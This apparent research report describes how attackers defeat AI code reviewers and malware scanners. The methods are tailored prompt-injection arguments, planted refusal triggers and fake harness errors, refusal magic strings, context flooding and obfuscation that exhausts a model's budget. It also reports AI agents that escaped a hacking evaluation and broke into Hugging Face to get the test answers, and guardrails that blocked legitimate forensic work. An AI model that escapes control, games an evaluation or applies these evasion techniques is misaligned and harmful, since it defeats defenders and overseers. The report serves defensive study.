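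Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested eight models on code in three programming languages. They compared reassuring and alarming versions of either the task wording, the result of an earlier analysis, or the code's supposed author, who ranged from a newly hired junior developer to a principal security engineer. On average, the task wording shifted the results by 33.2%, the earlier verdict by 23.5% and the author's standing by 18.4%. An outsider normally can't change the task wording, but can forge an author's name or an earlier scan report.

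The alarming versions led the models to flag more vulnerable code and more safe code, almost equally, so the models were no better at finding flaws. They often changed a verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the real problem. The context had mostly moved the threshold at which a model raises an alarm. This helps an attacker, who only needs to raise the threshold for one change. In a simulated review system, forged commit details and a fabricated scan report suppressed detection of up to 97% of the vulnerabilities that the model had previously found. Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words, which may have left the models less room to reason past the context.

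Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, ran a similar test and then attacked real tools. They first gave six models 497 files, half with a known vulnerability and half with the fix, under five descriptions that ranged from a firm statement that a flaw was present to a firm statement that it was absent, for a total of 14,910 queries. When the prompt firmly stated that the code was free of the flaw, GPT-4o mini's detection rate on the vulnerable files fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, fell from 95.7% to 88.8%. The 97.2% doesn't show that GPT-4o mini could tell vulnerable files from repaired ones, since it also flagged nearly 97% of the repaired files when the prompt was neutral.

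In the second part of their study, Alexopoulos and colleagues tried to put 33 known vulnerabilities back into 20 open-source projects. They submitted each one to a private copy of the project as a pull request, a proposed change that a project reviews before accepting it. Either Claude Code or the commercial service CodeRabbit reviewed the requests. When the requests had neutral descriptions, the tools rejected 29 of the 33.

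Stock phrases almost never helped. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried 264 requests with combinations of claimed expertise, claims of correctness and misleading descriptions. Only one did better than the neutral version, and the tool rejected it in all five repeat reviews. Some claims drew suspicion. Claude Code wrote in response to one request that real security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in comments. It also accepted a change with a neutral description but rejected it when the description falsely called it a security improvement.

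Tailored arguments worked far better. An attacking model, instructed not to appeal to authority, wrote a description explaining why the particular change was necessary and safe. If the tool rejected the request, the model read the review and rewrote the description to answer each objection, up to ten times. This got 32 of the 33 vulnerabilities approved, including 28 of the 29 that the tools had first rejected, for less than two dollars per attempt. For the content-management project strapi, the final description contained a bogus mathematical proof that users could not bypass its access controls, and Claude Code rated the change 10 out of 10 for security. CodeRabbit consistently rejected only one change, which ran text as code through a well-known dangerous function. It flagged the function every time, whatever the description said.

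When Alexopoulos and colleagues resubmitted the successful requests, Claude Code approved 76% of the repeats and CodeRabbit 66%. Feedback made the difference, since ten fresh descriptions written without it got at least one approval in only 7 of 17 difficult cases. One successful attack on CodeRabbit used forged evidence instead of an argument. CodeRabbit searched the code for a function that makes web output safe, and the attacker put the function's name in a comment where the search would find it. CodeRabbit dropped its objection even though the output was still unsafe.

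Comments inside the code can carry the same kind of argument. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) had a model write new functions containing a null-pointer dereference, a flaw in which a program follows an empty memory address and usually crashes. They ran each function through a detector, read its explanation, and had the model write a comment attacking the assumption behind the finding. If the detector flagged an address that an earlier step might leave empty, the model would write that code outside the file guaranteed it was not empty. With up to five rounds of refinement, these comments reversed 91% to 100% of correct findings on four detectors. A single fixed comment stating that the address was not empty reversed only 3% to 17%.

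Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried ten ways of presenting the claim. A step-by-step security analysis worked best, at 81%. Fabricated reports from analysis tools reached 70% to 74%. Invented test results reached only 46%, because detectors responded that tests do not cover every case. A plain one-line note that made the same kind of tailored claim reached 69%, so the false authority of a tool report added about five points at most. Most of the effect came from a specific claim that the detector could not check.

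This experiment used modest detectors, two of them small open models and two built on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, which may be why another experiment had a different result. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Thornton found that adversarial comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples. The results are compatible if newer models discount simple reassurance but still accept arguments that an attacker has refined against them, as Claude Code did with the pull requests.

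Attackers need feedback to refine an injection, which limits how far the code review results apply to a SOC. Open-source projects often publish their review setup, so an attacker can copy it and practise in private. The shop's visitor never sees the triage tool's prompt or reasoning, and would have to guess which objection to answer in the planted sentence.

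## Making the analysis stop with planted refusals and fake errors

An attacker can get a malicious file through without having it labelled benign if the model gives no verdict and the software around it lets files without a verdict pass.

### What a missing verdict is worth

Three quantities determine the share of malicious files that get past a scanner. Let s be the chance that the model gives no verdict on a malicious file, m the chance that a verdict it does give wrongly clears the file, and f the share of unanswered files that the software lets through. Then:

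miss rate = (1 − s)m + s·f

Suppose m is 5% and the attacker's text stops the analysis 60% of the time. The model judges the other 40% of files and wrongly clears 5% of those, which is 2% of the total. If the system fails open (f = 100%), the unanswered 60% also pass and the miss rate is 62%. If it fails closed (f = 0), the miss rate is 2%. Without stopping any analyses, the attacker would have to make the model wrongly clear 62% of files to reach the same miss rate as in the fail-open case.

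The 2% miss rate is lower than the 5% the scanner would have with no attack, but only because the system has held back 60% of the malicious files for somebody to deal with. An attacker could plant the same text in harmless files to lengthen the queue of held files. Holding an item back also gives less protection in a SOC than in a package scanner. A developer can't install a package that the scanner holds, but an unanswered alert usually concerns something that has already happened, so keeping it open helps only if an analyst reaches it in time.

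Many systems will fall between the extremes. If unanswered files go to a simpler scanner that misses 20% of malware, the miss rate in the example is 14%. Stopping the analysis helps the attacker whenever f is larger than m, because a malicious file is then more likely to pass if the model doesn't judge it. So a more accurate model makes this attack relatively more attractive, unless the fallback improves too.

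### How a refusal can look like a clean result

A scanner can easily let through, by accident, files that the model hasn't answered on. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, lists three forms that a refusal can take. The service can reject the input and return an error, the model can write a refusal as ordinary text, or a classifier separate from the model can cut the response off partway because it detects a policy violation.

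Only the rejected input shows up as an error. When the classifier intervenes, the software receives a successful response with "refusal" in the field for why the response ended, so monitoring that counts errors misses it. The service also marks refused items as "succeeded" in batch jobs, where a customer submits many requests together, as a team scanning a backlog of packages might. A scanner that searches each reply for the word "malicious" would find nothing in a refusal and could pass the file.

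A refusal can also affect more than the item that caused it. Anthropic tells developers to remove the offending text or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue. If a triage agent works through a night's alerts in one conversation, a single planted log line could stop it from analyzing any later alerts, including any that point to a real break-in.

### Planted refusals in malware

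Besides the request for a clean verdict that StepSecurity found, the Hades packages contained text that seems meant to prevent any verdict. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* (June 2026) covers 23 malicious package versions on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code, in addition to the 37 Socket had already reported. The credential-stealing program begins with a long comment containing fake system instructions and material that AI providers' policies forbid. According to SC Media, the comment includes instructions for the model to help produce biological and nuclear weapons.

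Socket expects the comment to cause refusals, confusion or a premature verdict in weak systems that feed the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted, but it did not report a test. Conventional methods, such as matching known strings or watching what the program does, still detect the malware. Socket's own AI scanner flagged one of the new packages, but that package contained only a loader, not the file with the comment, so this doesn't show that the scanner can resist the comment.

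The best evidence comes from a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through software packages. Hades is a branch of the same campaign. The sample opened with text resembling classified documents about weapons. Cohen, a researcher at the software company JFrog, gave it to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude refused in every setting, including the chatbot, direct access through the API (the interface that other programs use) and the coding agent Claude Code. Gemini refused through the API but identified the malware in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the disguised code.

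The two groups differed in whether a guardrail, a safety filter outside the model, screened the analysis. In the blocked cases, the model had started to describe the suspicious code when the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal. Cohen tested one file, did not report the number of repeats, and expected the results to change as vendors adjusted their filters. Still, the test suggests that s can be close to 100% for one product and close to zero for another, so an attacker who doesn't know which model the defender uses can't reliably predict whether the attack will work.

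Placing the text at the top of the file matters more against an agent that reads the file piece by piece, because the agent may stop before it reaches any code. It matters less against the filter, which weighs the whole input at once. The planted text is also a risk for the attacker, because an ordinary program has no reason to contain a message for an AI analyst. A scanner that treats the attempt as evidence can flag the file even when the model refuses.

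The technique has spread beyond criminals who steal credentials. In August 2026 ESET described a script that it attributes to the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099, which used it early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script contains a comment with a request for help building a nuclear weapon, and its code installs a program that fetches more malware. ESET calls the trick GuardBreaker. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* adds that UAC-0099 usually targets transport and energy organisations and has passed access to its victims to Sandworm, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence.

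ESET inferred the comment's purpose from its content and from UAC-0099's other recent malware, which also checked whether analysis tools were running. ESET did not report that the comment had stopped any scanner, and it published no test. The comment is much simpler than the text Cohen tested, so a filter that blocked one might not block the other.

### A test string that became a weapon

One planted refusal did work reliably. Anthropic had published a special string in its documentation that always made Claude refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* demonstrated that anyone who could get the string into a file, a log or a stored document could stop Claude from answering. This affected both Claude Code and Claude models in general. By May 2026 Anthropic had changed its service so that the string no longer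 triggered a refusal.

In the same month, someone tried to use the string to protect malware. TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the Shai-Hulud worm, released the worm's source code on the code-sharing site GitHub. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* found the string on the account of someone who had copied and begun to extend the code, and concluded that it was there to keep Claude Code from analysing the account. OX Security suspected a link to TeamPCP but could not confirm one. Dataminr (2026), a company that monitors public data for threats, attributes the use of such strings to TeamPCP itself. Neither source describes the string stopping an investigation of Shai-Hulud, and Anthropic may have released its fix before that could happen.

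Anthropic could disable the string because its only purpose was testing. Text about biological weapons is harder to deal with because the filter is supposed to react to it. To ignore the comment in a Hades package, the filter would have to classify the dangerous request as evidence under analysis rather than a request to be answered. That requires a distinction between data and instructions, which language models lack.

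### Fake errors

An attacker can also try to make the model stop by planting false signs that the analysis has already failed. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac program that steals passwords and browser data and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, links it with high confidence to a group of programs aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes in all, none of which it needs in order to run.

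The planted messages imitate the harness, the software that passes a sample to the model and runs tools for it, by copying the markers that a harness typically puts around a sample. Some report fake errors, such as expired credentials, processes that ran out of memory, a full disk and operations that failed repeatedly. Others falsely warn of injection vulnerabilities. SentinelLABS believes the aim is to make the model abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

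SentinelLABS did not measure the program's effect on a real tool. It examined the program without running it and did not report giving it to an AI triage system. The approach could work, since Nakajima's payload also pretended that the data had ended and often produced a false report. But that attack was designed to produce one particular answer, and it doesn't show how often a model would accept 38 failures in a row as real.

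If fake errors do work, they would affect more models than planted refusals. A planted refusal depends on a safety filter or on the model's training to decline a topic, but a fake error only requires the model to mistake text in the sample for a message from its harness, so a model running locally with no filter could be just as vulnerable. The failure would also be harder to notice, because the model would write an ordinary answer, perhaps saying that it could not complete the analysis, with nothing to mark it as a refusal. Defenders can check the model's explanation against the harness's own records, which show whether it really ran out of memory. An attacker can also prevent a usable verdict by filling a file with comments, which can lead the model to return a malformed answer.

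### The same trick against attacking agents

The most extensive measurements of planted refusals come from defenders who used them against AI attackers. Tracebit, which sells decoy files and credentials called canaries, put text meant to trigger a refusal inside a decoy and let AI agents attack the network around it. Tracebit calls such text a "context bomb", and its *Context Bombs* (2026) reports 152 runs with five models.

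Each agent started with a low-privilege account in an imitation of a company's Amazon cloud environment, which contained about 300 resources and enough deliberate mistakes to allow ten different attacks. The agents had orders to explore it fully and do as much as they could without destroying anything. Half of the comparison used this environment unchanged, and the other half added a single decoy password containing the planted text, which the agents knew nothing about.

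The agents gained full administrator access in 57% of runs without the text and 5% of runs with it. The share of runs that ended in administrator access plus a lasting foothold fell from 36% to 1%, and the share that completed at least one of the ten attacks fell from 91% to 15%. Tracebit highlighted these results for individual models.

| Attacking model | Outcome | Clean environment | With planted text |
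|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack | 90% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack | 80% | 22% |

Text about dangerous biology stopped the two American models. The three Chinese models, which ran on Chinese providers' services, stopped most often at Chinese-language text about politically sensitive topics. An attacker who guesses which model a defender uses could tailor a payload to it.

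Many strings that cause a refusal in a short prompt fail when an agent reads them in the middle of an attack, after tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit's researchers tested candidates on agents doing routine tasks in a smaller simulated environment, discarded most of them, and ran the full test with the rest. Combining a sensitive topic with an urgent notice to the AI or a fake end-of-data marker often made the text more effective.

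Dilution also affects defensive systems. A scanner that checks one small file gives the model little else to read, much like the short prompts in which even crude text can work. A response agent several hours into an investigation has read far more, so a comment like GuardBreaker's would probably affect it less. But Tracebit's final strings show that short text can stop an agent even then. Encoding the text in base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, preserved the effect in about 90% of cases on models that easily recognise and decode it.

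The study has limits. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 in each environment, and zero successes in 15 runs would be unsurprising even with a true success rate of 15%. The clean environment had no decoy, so the comparison doesn't separate the text's effect from the decoy's, although a plain decoy is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Tracebit also sells the product it tested. It did not test OpenAI's models or models whose users have removed their safety training, so, as Help Net Security also noted, it's unclear whether the method works against an attacker who uses one of them.

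### When the evidence itself triggers a refusal

A defender's model can refuse even when nobody has planted text to trigger a refusal. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability and were looking for the answers to the test.

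Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort its telemetry, then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the team first sent this material to leading models through commercial APIs. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

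The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so Hugging Face's requests no longer passed through an outside provider's filters, and the stolen credentials in the log stayed inside the company. Hugging Face estimated that AI helped it finish the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

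The disclosure didn't name the models that had refused, but a longer technical report on 27 July did. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the guardrails treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one. GLM-5.2 then worked out how the agents had encoded the data they sent, decoded the hidden programs and helped build a tool for reading the log. A simple search of the log found only a quarter of the secrets that decoding recovered.

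The refusals hampered the investigation but don't seem to have prolonged the break-in. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun reconstructing it with open-source models when OpenAI's staff made contact. Neither company has said how long the refusals delayed the investigation. Hugging Face had the computers and expertise to run a large model itself, but a smaller organisation might have had no alternative ready. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, published in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes a similar experience the newsletter's team had with closed models.

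An attacker could cause this kind of refusal without mentioning weapons, because real attack code may be enough to trigger it. A defender can't remove that code from the evidence without removing what needs analysis, and a scanner would have no suspicious message to detect.

### Do strict refusals weaken defenders?

Hugging Face described an asymmetry in which its attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while the providers' policies blocked Hugging Face's own forensic work. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concluded that incident response teams should test their AI tools on real malicious material before they need them and keep a local model available. Neither asked providers to drop their filters, and Hugging Face wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

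Other security workers were more critical a month earlier, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Requests about cybersecurity went automatically to the weaker Opus 4.8. Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* collected complaints from people who check the code behind cryptocurrencies for flaws. One executive said that the model "outright refuses" to audit such code, and a developer reported that every security-related prompt set off the safeguards. The filters also caught harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that "What is protein?" sent the user to the weaker model, although the same question worked two days later.

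Anthropic says its filters are strict because of the model's hacking ability. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of that ability, so without the filters any customer would get it. The company told critics that it had put a safe and early release first, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and Understanding AI reported that the company was working to reduce false alarms. A user whose request is sent to Opus instead of being refused still gets an answer. For defenders who build their own tools, Anthropic recommends retrying a refused request on another Claude model, because the same model will usually refuse again. This helps only if the other model accepts the material, and in Cohen's test every Claude setup refused.

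The evidence that attackers escape these limits is mixed. Hugging Face wrote about its unrestricted attacker before anyone outside OpenAI knew who the attacker was. SANS Internet Storm Center points out that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals to measure the most they could do. Most attackers can't reduce refusals this way. Tracebit couldn't make Fable attack its test environment, and it needed special permission from Anthropic to use Opus. But it cites a June 2026 Anthropic report that criminals were misusing Anthropic's models through Claude Code. Attackers can also download open-weight models as easily as Hugging Face did. Strict filters therefore probably hinder attackers who depend on hosted models and do much less against those who can run their own.

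Developers' main answer to the complaint is trusted access, which means lifting some restrictions for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos and announced a broader programme. It also runs a Cyber Verification Program, through which defenders can apply for an exemption from blocks on security work that could help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber offers verified practitioners a version of its model that refuses less often. Such a programme might have spared Hugging Face its detour if the company had enrolled before the attack and the exemption had covered the models it wanted to use, since Tracebit's permission, for example, covered only Opus.

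Trusted access does much less against planted refusals, because checking the user does not change what the attacker wrote in the file. The Opus agents in Tracebit's experiment had permission to carry out cyberattacks, but text about biology still stopped all of them before they gained administrator access. The Hades and GuardBreaker comments also contain requests about weapons rather than hacking, so an exemption for security work might not cover them. A wider exemption that included biological and nuclear topics would remove the protection that developers consider most important, and few security teams could show that they need it.

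Running an open-weight model locally removes the provider's filter, but not any refusals the model learned in training. The Chinese models that stopped at political text in Tracebit's test ran on their providers' services, and Tracebit didn't try the same text on local copies. A local model would also still be at risk from fake errors like those in macOS.Gaslight, which don't involve a safety filter.

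## Overloading the model with large inputs and costly analysis

Planted refusals and fake errors work only if the model reads the attacker's text and reacts to it. An attacker can also defeat the analysis through quantity alone, without writing any text for the model. Quantity can cause three different failures.

Software truncates an input by cutting off whatever exceeds the context window or a smaller limit set by the operator. The model then judges only what is left, and unless the software marks the cut, nothing in the prompt shows that anything is missing. For example, Canale's triage tool has a 25-event limit, so an intruder might push a revealing event out of the input by following it with 25 routine ones.

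Dilution occurs when the whole input fits in the model's context window but the important part is tiny. For example, the model may overlook a few lines that steal passwords among a hundred thousand lines of ordinary code.

Budget exhaustion affects models that work in many steps. To understand a compiled program, an agent may read it function by function, write scripts to decode parts of it, and test its guesses. Every step uses tokens, money and time, which operators usually cap. An attacker can make a program so laborious to understand that the analysis reaches a cap before it finishes, even if the model would eventually have succeeded.

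### Reassuring comments in 100 malicious scripts

Cloudflare lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its network, and the automated checks on these programs increasingly rely on language models. In March 2026 its threat intelligence team found a script for tunnelling internet traffic. It contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was legitimate and safe. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes the team's later tests of whether such notices work.

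In a small first experiment, the models saw only 2,000-token snippets with the notices at the top, and the notices made detection more likely for most of the cheaper models. The main experiment used 100 whole scripts that Cloudflare had confirmed as malicious or abusive: 52 for phishing, 35 for proxies or tunnels, and the rest for abusive file hosting or streaming. A program created 23 variants of each script by inserting between 1 and 1,000 reassuring comments at random points, in English, Estonian, Arabic, Chinese or Russian. Seven unnamed models judged the variants in 18,400 calls. (One pass would need only 16,100 calls, so some runs were probably repeats.) Four models were fast and cheap, and three were their makers' flagship "frontier" systems.

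| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper model 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper model 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper model 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |
| Frontier model 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier model 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier model 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |

Twenty comments cut one model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. No other model lost more than five points, and four gained. With 1,000 comments, five of the seven models detected more scripts than they had with none, and the model that had lost the most partly recovered. Cloudflare attributes the reversal to repetition, because a reassuring comment that can pass for documentation on its own looks like fraud when it appears a thousand times. Differences of a few points mean little with 100 scripts, but the agreement among five models suggests that the reversal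 is real.

The language of the comments clearly affected one model, cheaper model 3. With 1,000 comments, it flagged 82% of the scripts when the comments were in Russian and 68% when they were in English. Cloudflare also reports that frontier models 2 and 3 were biased against Chinese and Arabic comments, but with 1,000 comments, their flagging rates for those languages were within four percentage points of their rates for English.

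The test set contained no harmless scripts, so the detection rates don't show whether a model recognized malicious code or flagged nearly everything. This matters most for the model that started at 90%, which had the smallest context window, about 376 KB of code. Only 67 of the 100 scripts were smaller than 3 MB, so a 90% rate across all 100 would require flagging at least 23 of the 33 larger ones after reading at most an eighth of each. Either the model did this, or the percentage excludes scripts for which it gave no usable answer. In both cases, 90% is a doubtful baseline for measuring the effect of the comments.

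### The share of comments and the size of the file

Cloudflare concludes that the share of comments in a file matters more than their number. The average detection rate was 67.3% for the original scripts. It fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, but rose to 77% when they made up 1% to 10%, and to 98% to 99% when they made up more than a quarter. On this reading, a small share of reassuring comments makes the model more likely to judge the file benign, but a large share makes the attack easier to detect.

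File size is probably a better explanation for most of this pattern. Twenty comments make up less than 1% of a file only if it is large, and more than a quarter only if it is small. File size had a very large effect by itself.

| Script size | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
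| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Among scripts of similar size, 20 comments changed the detection rate by between −7 and +5 points. The models caught about 91% of the scripts under 3 MB and about 15% of the larger ones. Scripts over 3 MB make up a third of the whole set. If they accounted for half of the results in the under-1% group, that group would average 53% even if the comments had no effect. Similarly, the 98% to 99% for comment-heavy files is close to the rate for small scripts with no comments. The comparison by model avoids this problem because each model judged the same scripts with few and many comments.

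The fall from near 100% below 500 KB to between 12% and 18% above 3 MB is the study's most important result. The largest scripts consisted mainly of standard libraries, such as React, which is used to build web pages, or a kit for working with the TON blockchain. Legitimate web applications include the same libraries, so the padding does not harm the attacker's reputation and contains no message for a filter to find. Removing comments, one of the clean-up steps Cloudflare recommends, would leave all of the padding in place.

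### Did the model miss the code or never receive it?

It is unclear from the study how much of this fall came from truncation and how much from dilution. The models' context windows held between 376 KB and 2.8 MB of code, so a script larger than 3 MB was too big for any of them. Cloudflare trimmed 47 scripts to fit, which must include the 33 largest. A benign verdict on a trimmed script was correct for the text the model received if the trimming had removed the malicious lines, and a mistake if it had not.

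Cloudflare believes that both happened. It reports that models failed to find malicious logic among thousands of lines of library code even with a 2.8 MB window. In one example, the malicious code sent stolen data through the messaging service Telegram. But Cloudflare gives no detection rate for scripts that a model received in full. The 13 scripts between 500 KB and 3 MB don't settle the question, because there are too few and they fitted into some models' windows but not others'.

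An experiment could separate dilution from truncation by taking a short script that a model reliably catches and adding library code in steps, always staying within the window. Any fall in detection would then be due to dilution. A larger window fixes truncation but not dilution, and may even make room for more padding. Cutting a large script into pieces and judging each one addresses both, since the model reads everything and each malicious line has less code around it. It also costs more, and every extra piece gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Truncation affects guard models at much smaller input sizes than the main model, because their windows are short.

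### Malformed answers

With 1,000 or more comments, frontier models 1 and 3 sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of an answer in the required format. As with planted refusals, the outcome then depends on whether the scanner fails open or closed. Both models were also among those whose detection rates rose at that volume.

Cloudflare doesn't report how often the model gave malformed answers, and it excludes them from its detection rates by share of comments. A fail-open scanner, which lets a script through when it gets no verdict, would do worse than those rates. Frontier model 1 missed 24% of the scripts that had 1,000 comments. If one reply in ten were also malformed, a fail-open scanner would miss about 32%.

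The study has other limits. A program inserted the comments, and an attacker writing them for a particular script could be subtler. The models ran on Cloudflare's own platform, and other providers may process requests and replies differently.

### A package padded with one phrase

The notices that started Cloudflare's study combined a message with a flood of text. ESET describes an npm package that relied almost entirely on flooding. Its main file repeated "You're absolutely right!", a phrase chatbots are known for overusing, tens of thousands of times before the malicious script, apparently to fill the context window so that the model never reached the script. Socket has announced research on an npm package, possibly the same one, that combined flooding, prompt injection, disguised code and comments meant to trigger safety filters.

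ESET does not report testing the package against a scanner. The padding phrase takes about five or six tokens, so 30,000 copies would add up to roughly 150,000 to 180,000 tokens. That would overflow a 128,000-token context window but leave most of a million-token window free.

The effect of an overflow depends on the software. If it cuts off the end of the file, the model reads thousands of copies of a harmless phrase and none of the malicious code. If the model's provider rejects the request as too long, the scanner gets no verdict. If the software splits the file into pieces, the script is in a later piece with little or no padding, and the attack only makes the scan more expensive.

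A simple program can also spot the phrase without a model by counting repeated lines. An attacker would do better to pad the file with ordinary library code, like the large scripts in Cloudflare's study, because the code takes up as much room and attracts no attention. ESET expects other variants, including oddly structured files that tools parse only in part, and advises security teams to treat a missing answer as a reason for further checks.

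### Programs that take too long to understand

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to read. It has long favoured the person hiding something, because a tool can apply it in moments while a human analyst may need days to undo it. Language models have narrowed that gap, and Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes an April 2026 experiment to find out by how much.

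The researchers wrote a small program that checks a password. The password isn't stored in the program, so an analyst has to work out the checking method and reverse it. They used Tigress, a powerful academic obfuscator, to make 21 disguised versions. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the password from each version and from the original. It had a standard tool for reading compiled programs and could write and run its own scripts, but the task was to solve each program without running it. A second copy of the model supervised the work and stopped any attempt that kept repeating itself without progress. Two of the 22 attempts hung, which left 20 to score.

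| Obfuscation | Programs scored | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One technique | 6 | 4 |
| Two techniques | 6 | 3 |
| Several layers | 7 | 0 |

The model solved 8 of the 20, and none of the heavily layered ones. Elastic Security Labs gives an average cost of $2.39 per success and $4.83 per failure, though the individual results in its table average about $2.03 per success. The unprotected program took two minutes and cost 43 cents, while the most expensive success took 25 minutes and cost $6. The failures would have cost more if the supervisor had let them continue, so the $4.83 average depends partly on when it stopped them.

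When the model failed, it had often made partial progress. In a program that generates its real instructions only as it runs, the model identified the mechanism that generates them but couldn't recover the numbers it needed to find the password. Another program used two layers of virtualisation, meaning it ran on an imitation computer inside another imitation computer. The model decoded the outer layer but had spent most of its budget by then. Elastic Security Labs thinks the model could have finished with more money and a little guidance.

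The researchers also applied the same techniques, at their most aggressive settings, to six programs the model had already solved. The model solved all six again, but the cost of solving one rose from $1.47 to $6.60 and the time from 8 minutes to 35. That program combined complicated arithmetic with a technique that merges a function's steps into one long, unstructured block. Virtualisation slowed the model less, apparently because it leaves the code in small pieces. Long functions seem to have been harder for the model than intricate ones, which fits the pattern in Cloudflare's large scripts.

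### Obfuscation built to defeat one model

Tigress predates language models, and the researchers next designed obfuscation specifically to defeat Opus 4.6, using Opus 4.6 to write the code. They gave each new version to a fresh copy of the model, read its reasoning to see which clue led it to the answer, removed that clue and tried again. An attacker with access to the same model could do this too. The same method made the pull requests and code comments in other experiments persuasive.

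One design forces the model to simulate a long chain of steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. A computer runs the program in about 55 milliseconds, but an analyst who can't run it has to work through every step in order. On an early version, the model understood the scheme, decided that it would have to run the program, and stopped after 10 minutes and $1.50. On a later version, it attempted the simulation and spent 56 minutes and roughly the full $10 that the project allowed for each program. It did not recover the password from either version.

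Another design exploits the model's tendency to stop at a plausible answer. The program is an ordinary, working encryption utility with the password check hidden inside. The model found the hidden part in the first six versions but not in the seventh, even though the researchers had told it that something was there. It scored 1 out of 5 on the seventh after 12 minutes and $5.20. Without the hint, it described the utility, looked no further and scored 0, at a lower cost. This is a bad result for a scanner, because a quick and confident benign verdict gives nobody a reason to check.

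The remaining design works mainly by dilution, scattering the password check among thousands of similar-looking functions. The model solved the original version in under 12 minutes for $2.56, using a shortcut to distinguish the real functions from the decoys. After the researchers removed the shortcut, the model spent 46 minutes and $8.83 and returned a wrong answer.

These results come from one small puzzle and one model, which its maker has since replaced with stronger ones. The researchers believe a skilled human would see through the concealed password check within five minutes. The program takes little computation to run but a lot to simulate, and Elastic Security Labs expects that advantage to fade once agents can run the programs they analyse. But the designs came out of a one-week project, and the researchers think "any motivated operator" could match it in a long weekend.

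### What this costs a bulk scanner

Including the money spent on failures, each program that the model solved in the main experiment cost about $9.60. An analyst can spend $10 and an hour on one important program, but a scanner that judges every new package in a registry can't spend that much on each. Analyzing 10,000 files a day would cost $4,300 at the 43 cents spent on the unprotected program. At the average cost of a failed analysis, it would cost $48,300 a day and produce no answers.

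Operators therefore cap spending per file, and an attacker only needs to make the analysis cost more than the cap. Under a limit of $3 per file, the model would have solved six of the 20 programs instead of eight. At the aggressive settings, one of those six cost $6.60, so it would have escaped the scanner even though the model could solve it. The attacker can generate as many variants as they like with the obfuscator at almost no cost, while the defender pays to analyse each one. Harmless files that are expensive to analyse would drain the same budget, much as a flood of alerts uses up analysts' time. ESET adds that an attacker might steer an agent towards actions that need a person's approval, which would use up time instead of tokens.

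The experiment overstates the difficulty in one respect, because a scanner only has to decide whether a program is malicious, which is usually easier than recovering a password from it. The scanner could also treat heavy obfuscation as suspicious. That would catch some of these programs, but it would also raise false alarms on legitimate software that companies obfuscate to protect their code. A cheaper approach is to run the program in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a suspicious file does. The chain of steps that cost $10 to analyze with the model would run in 55 milliseconds. But the sandbox's record can itself become too large.

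### Records that break the pipeline before a model sees them

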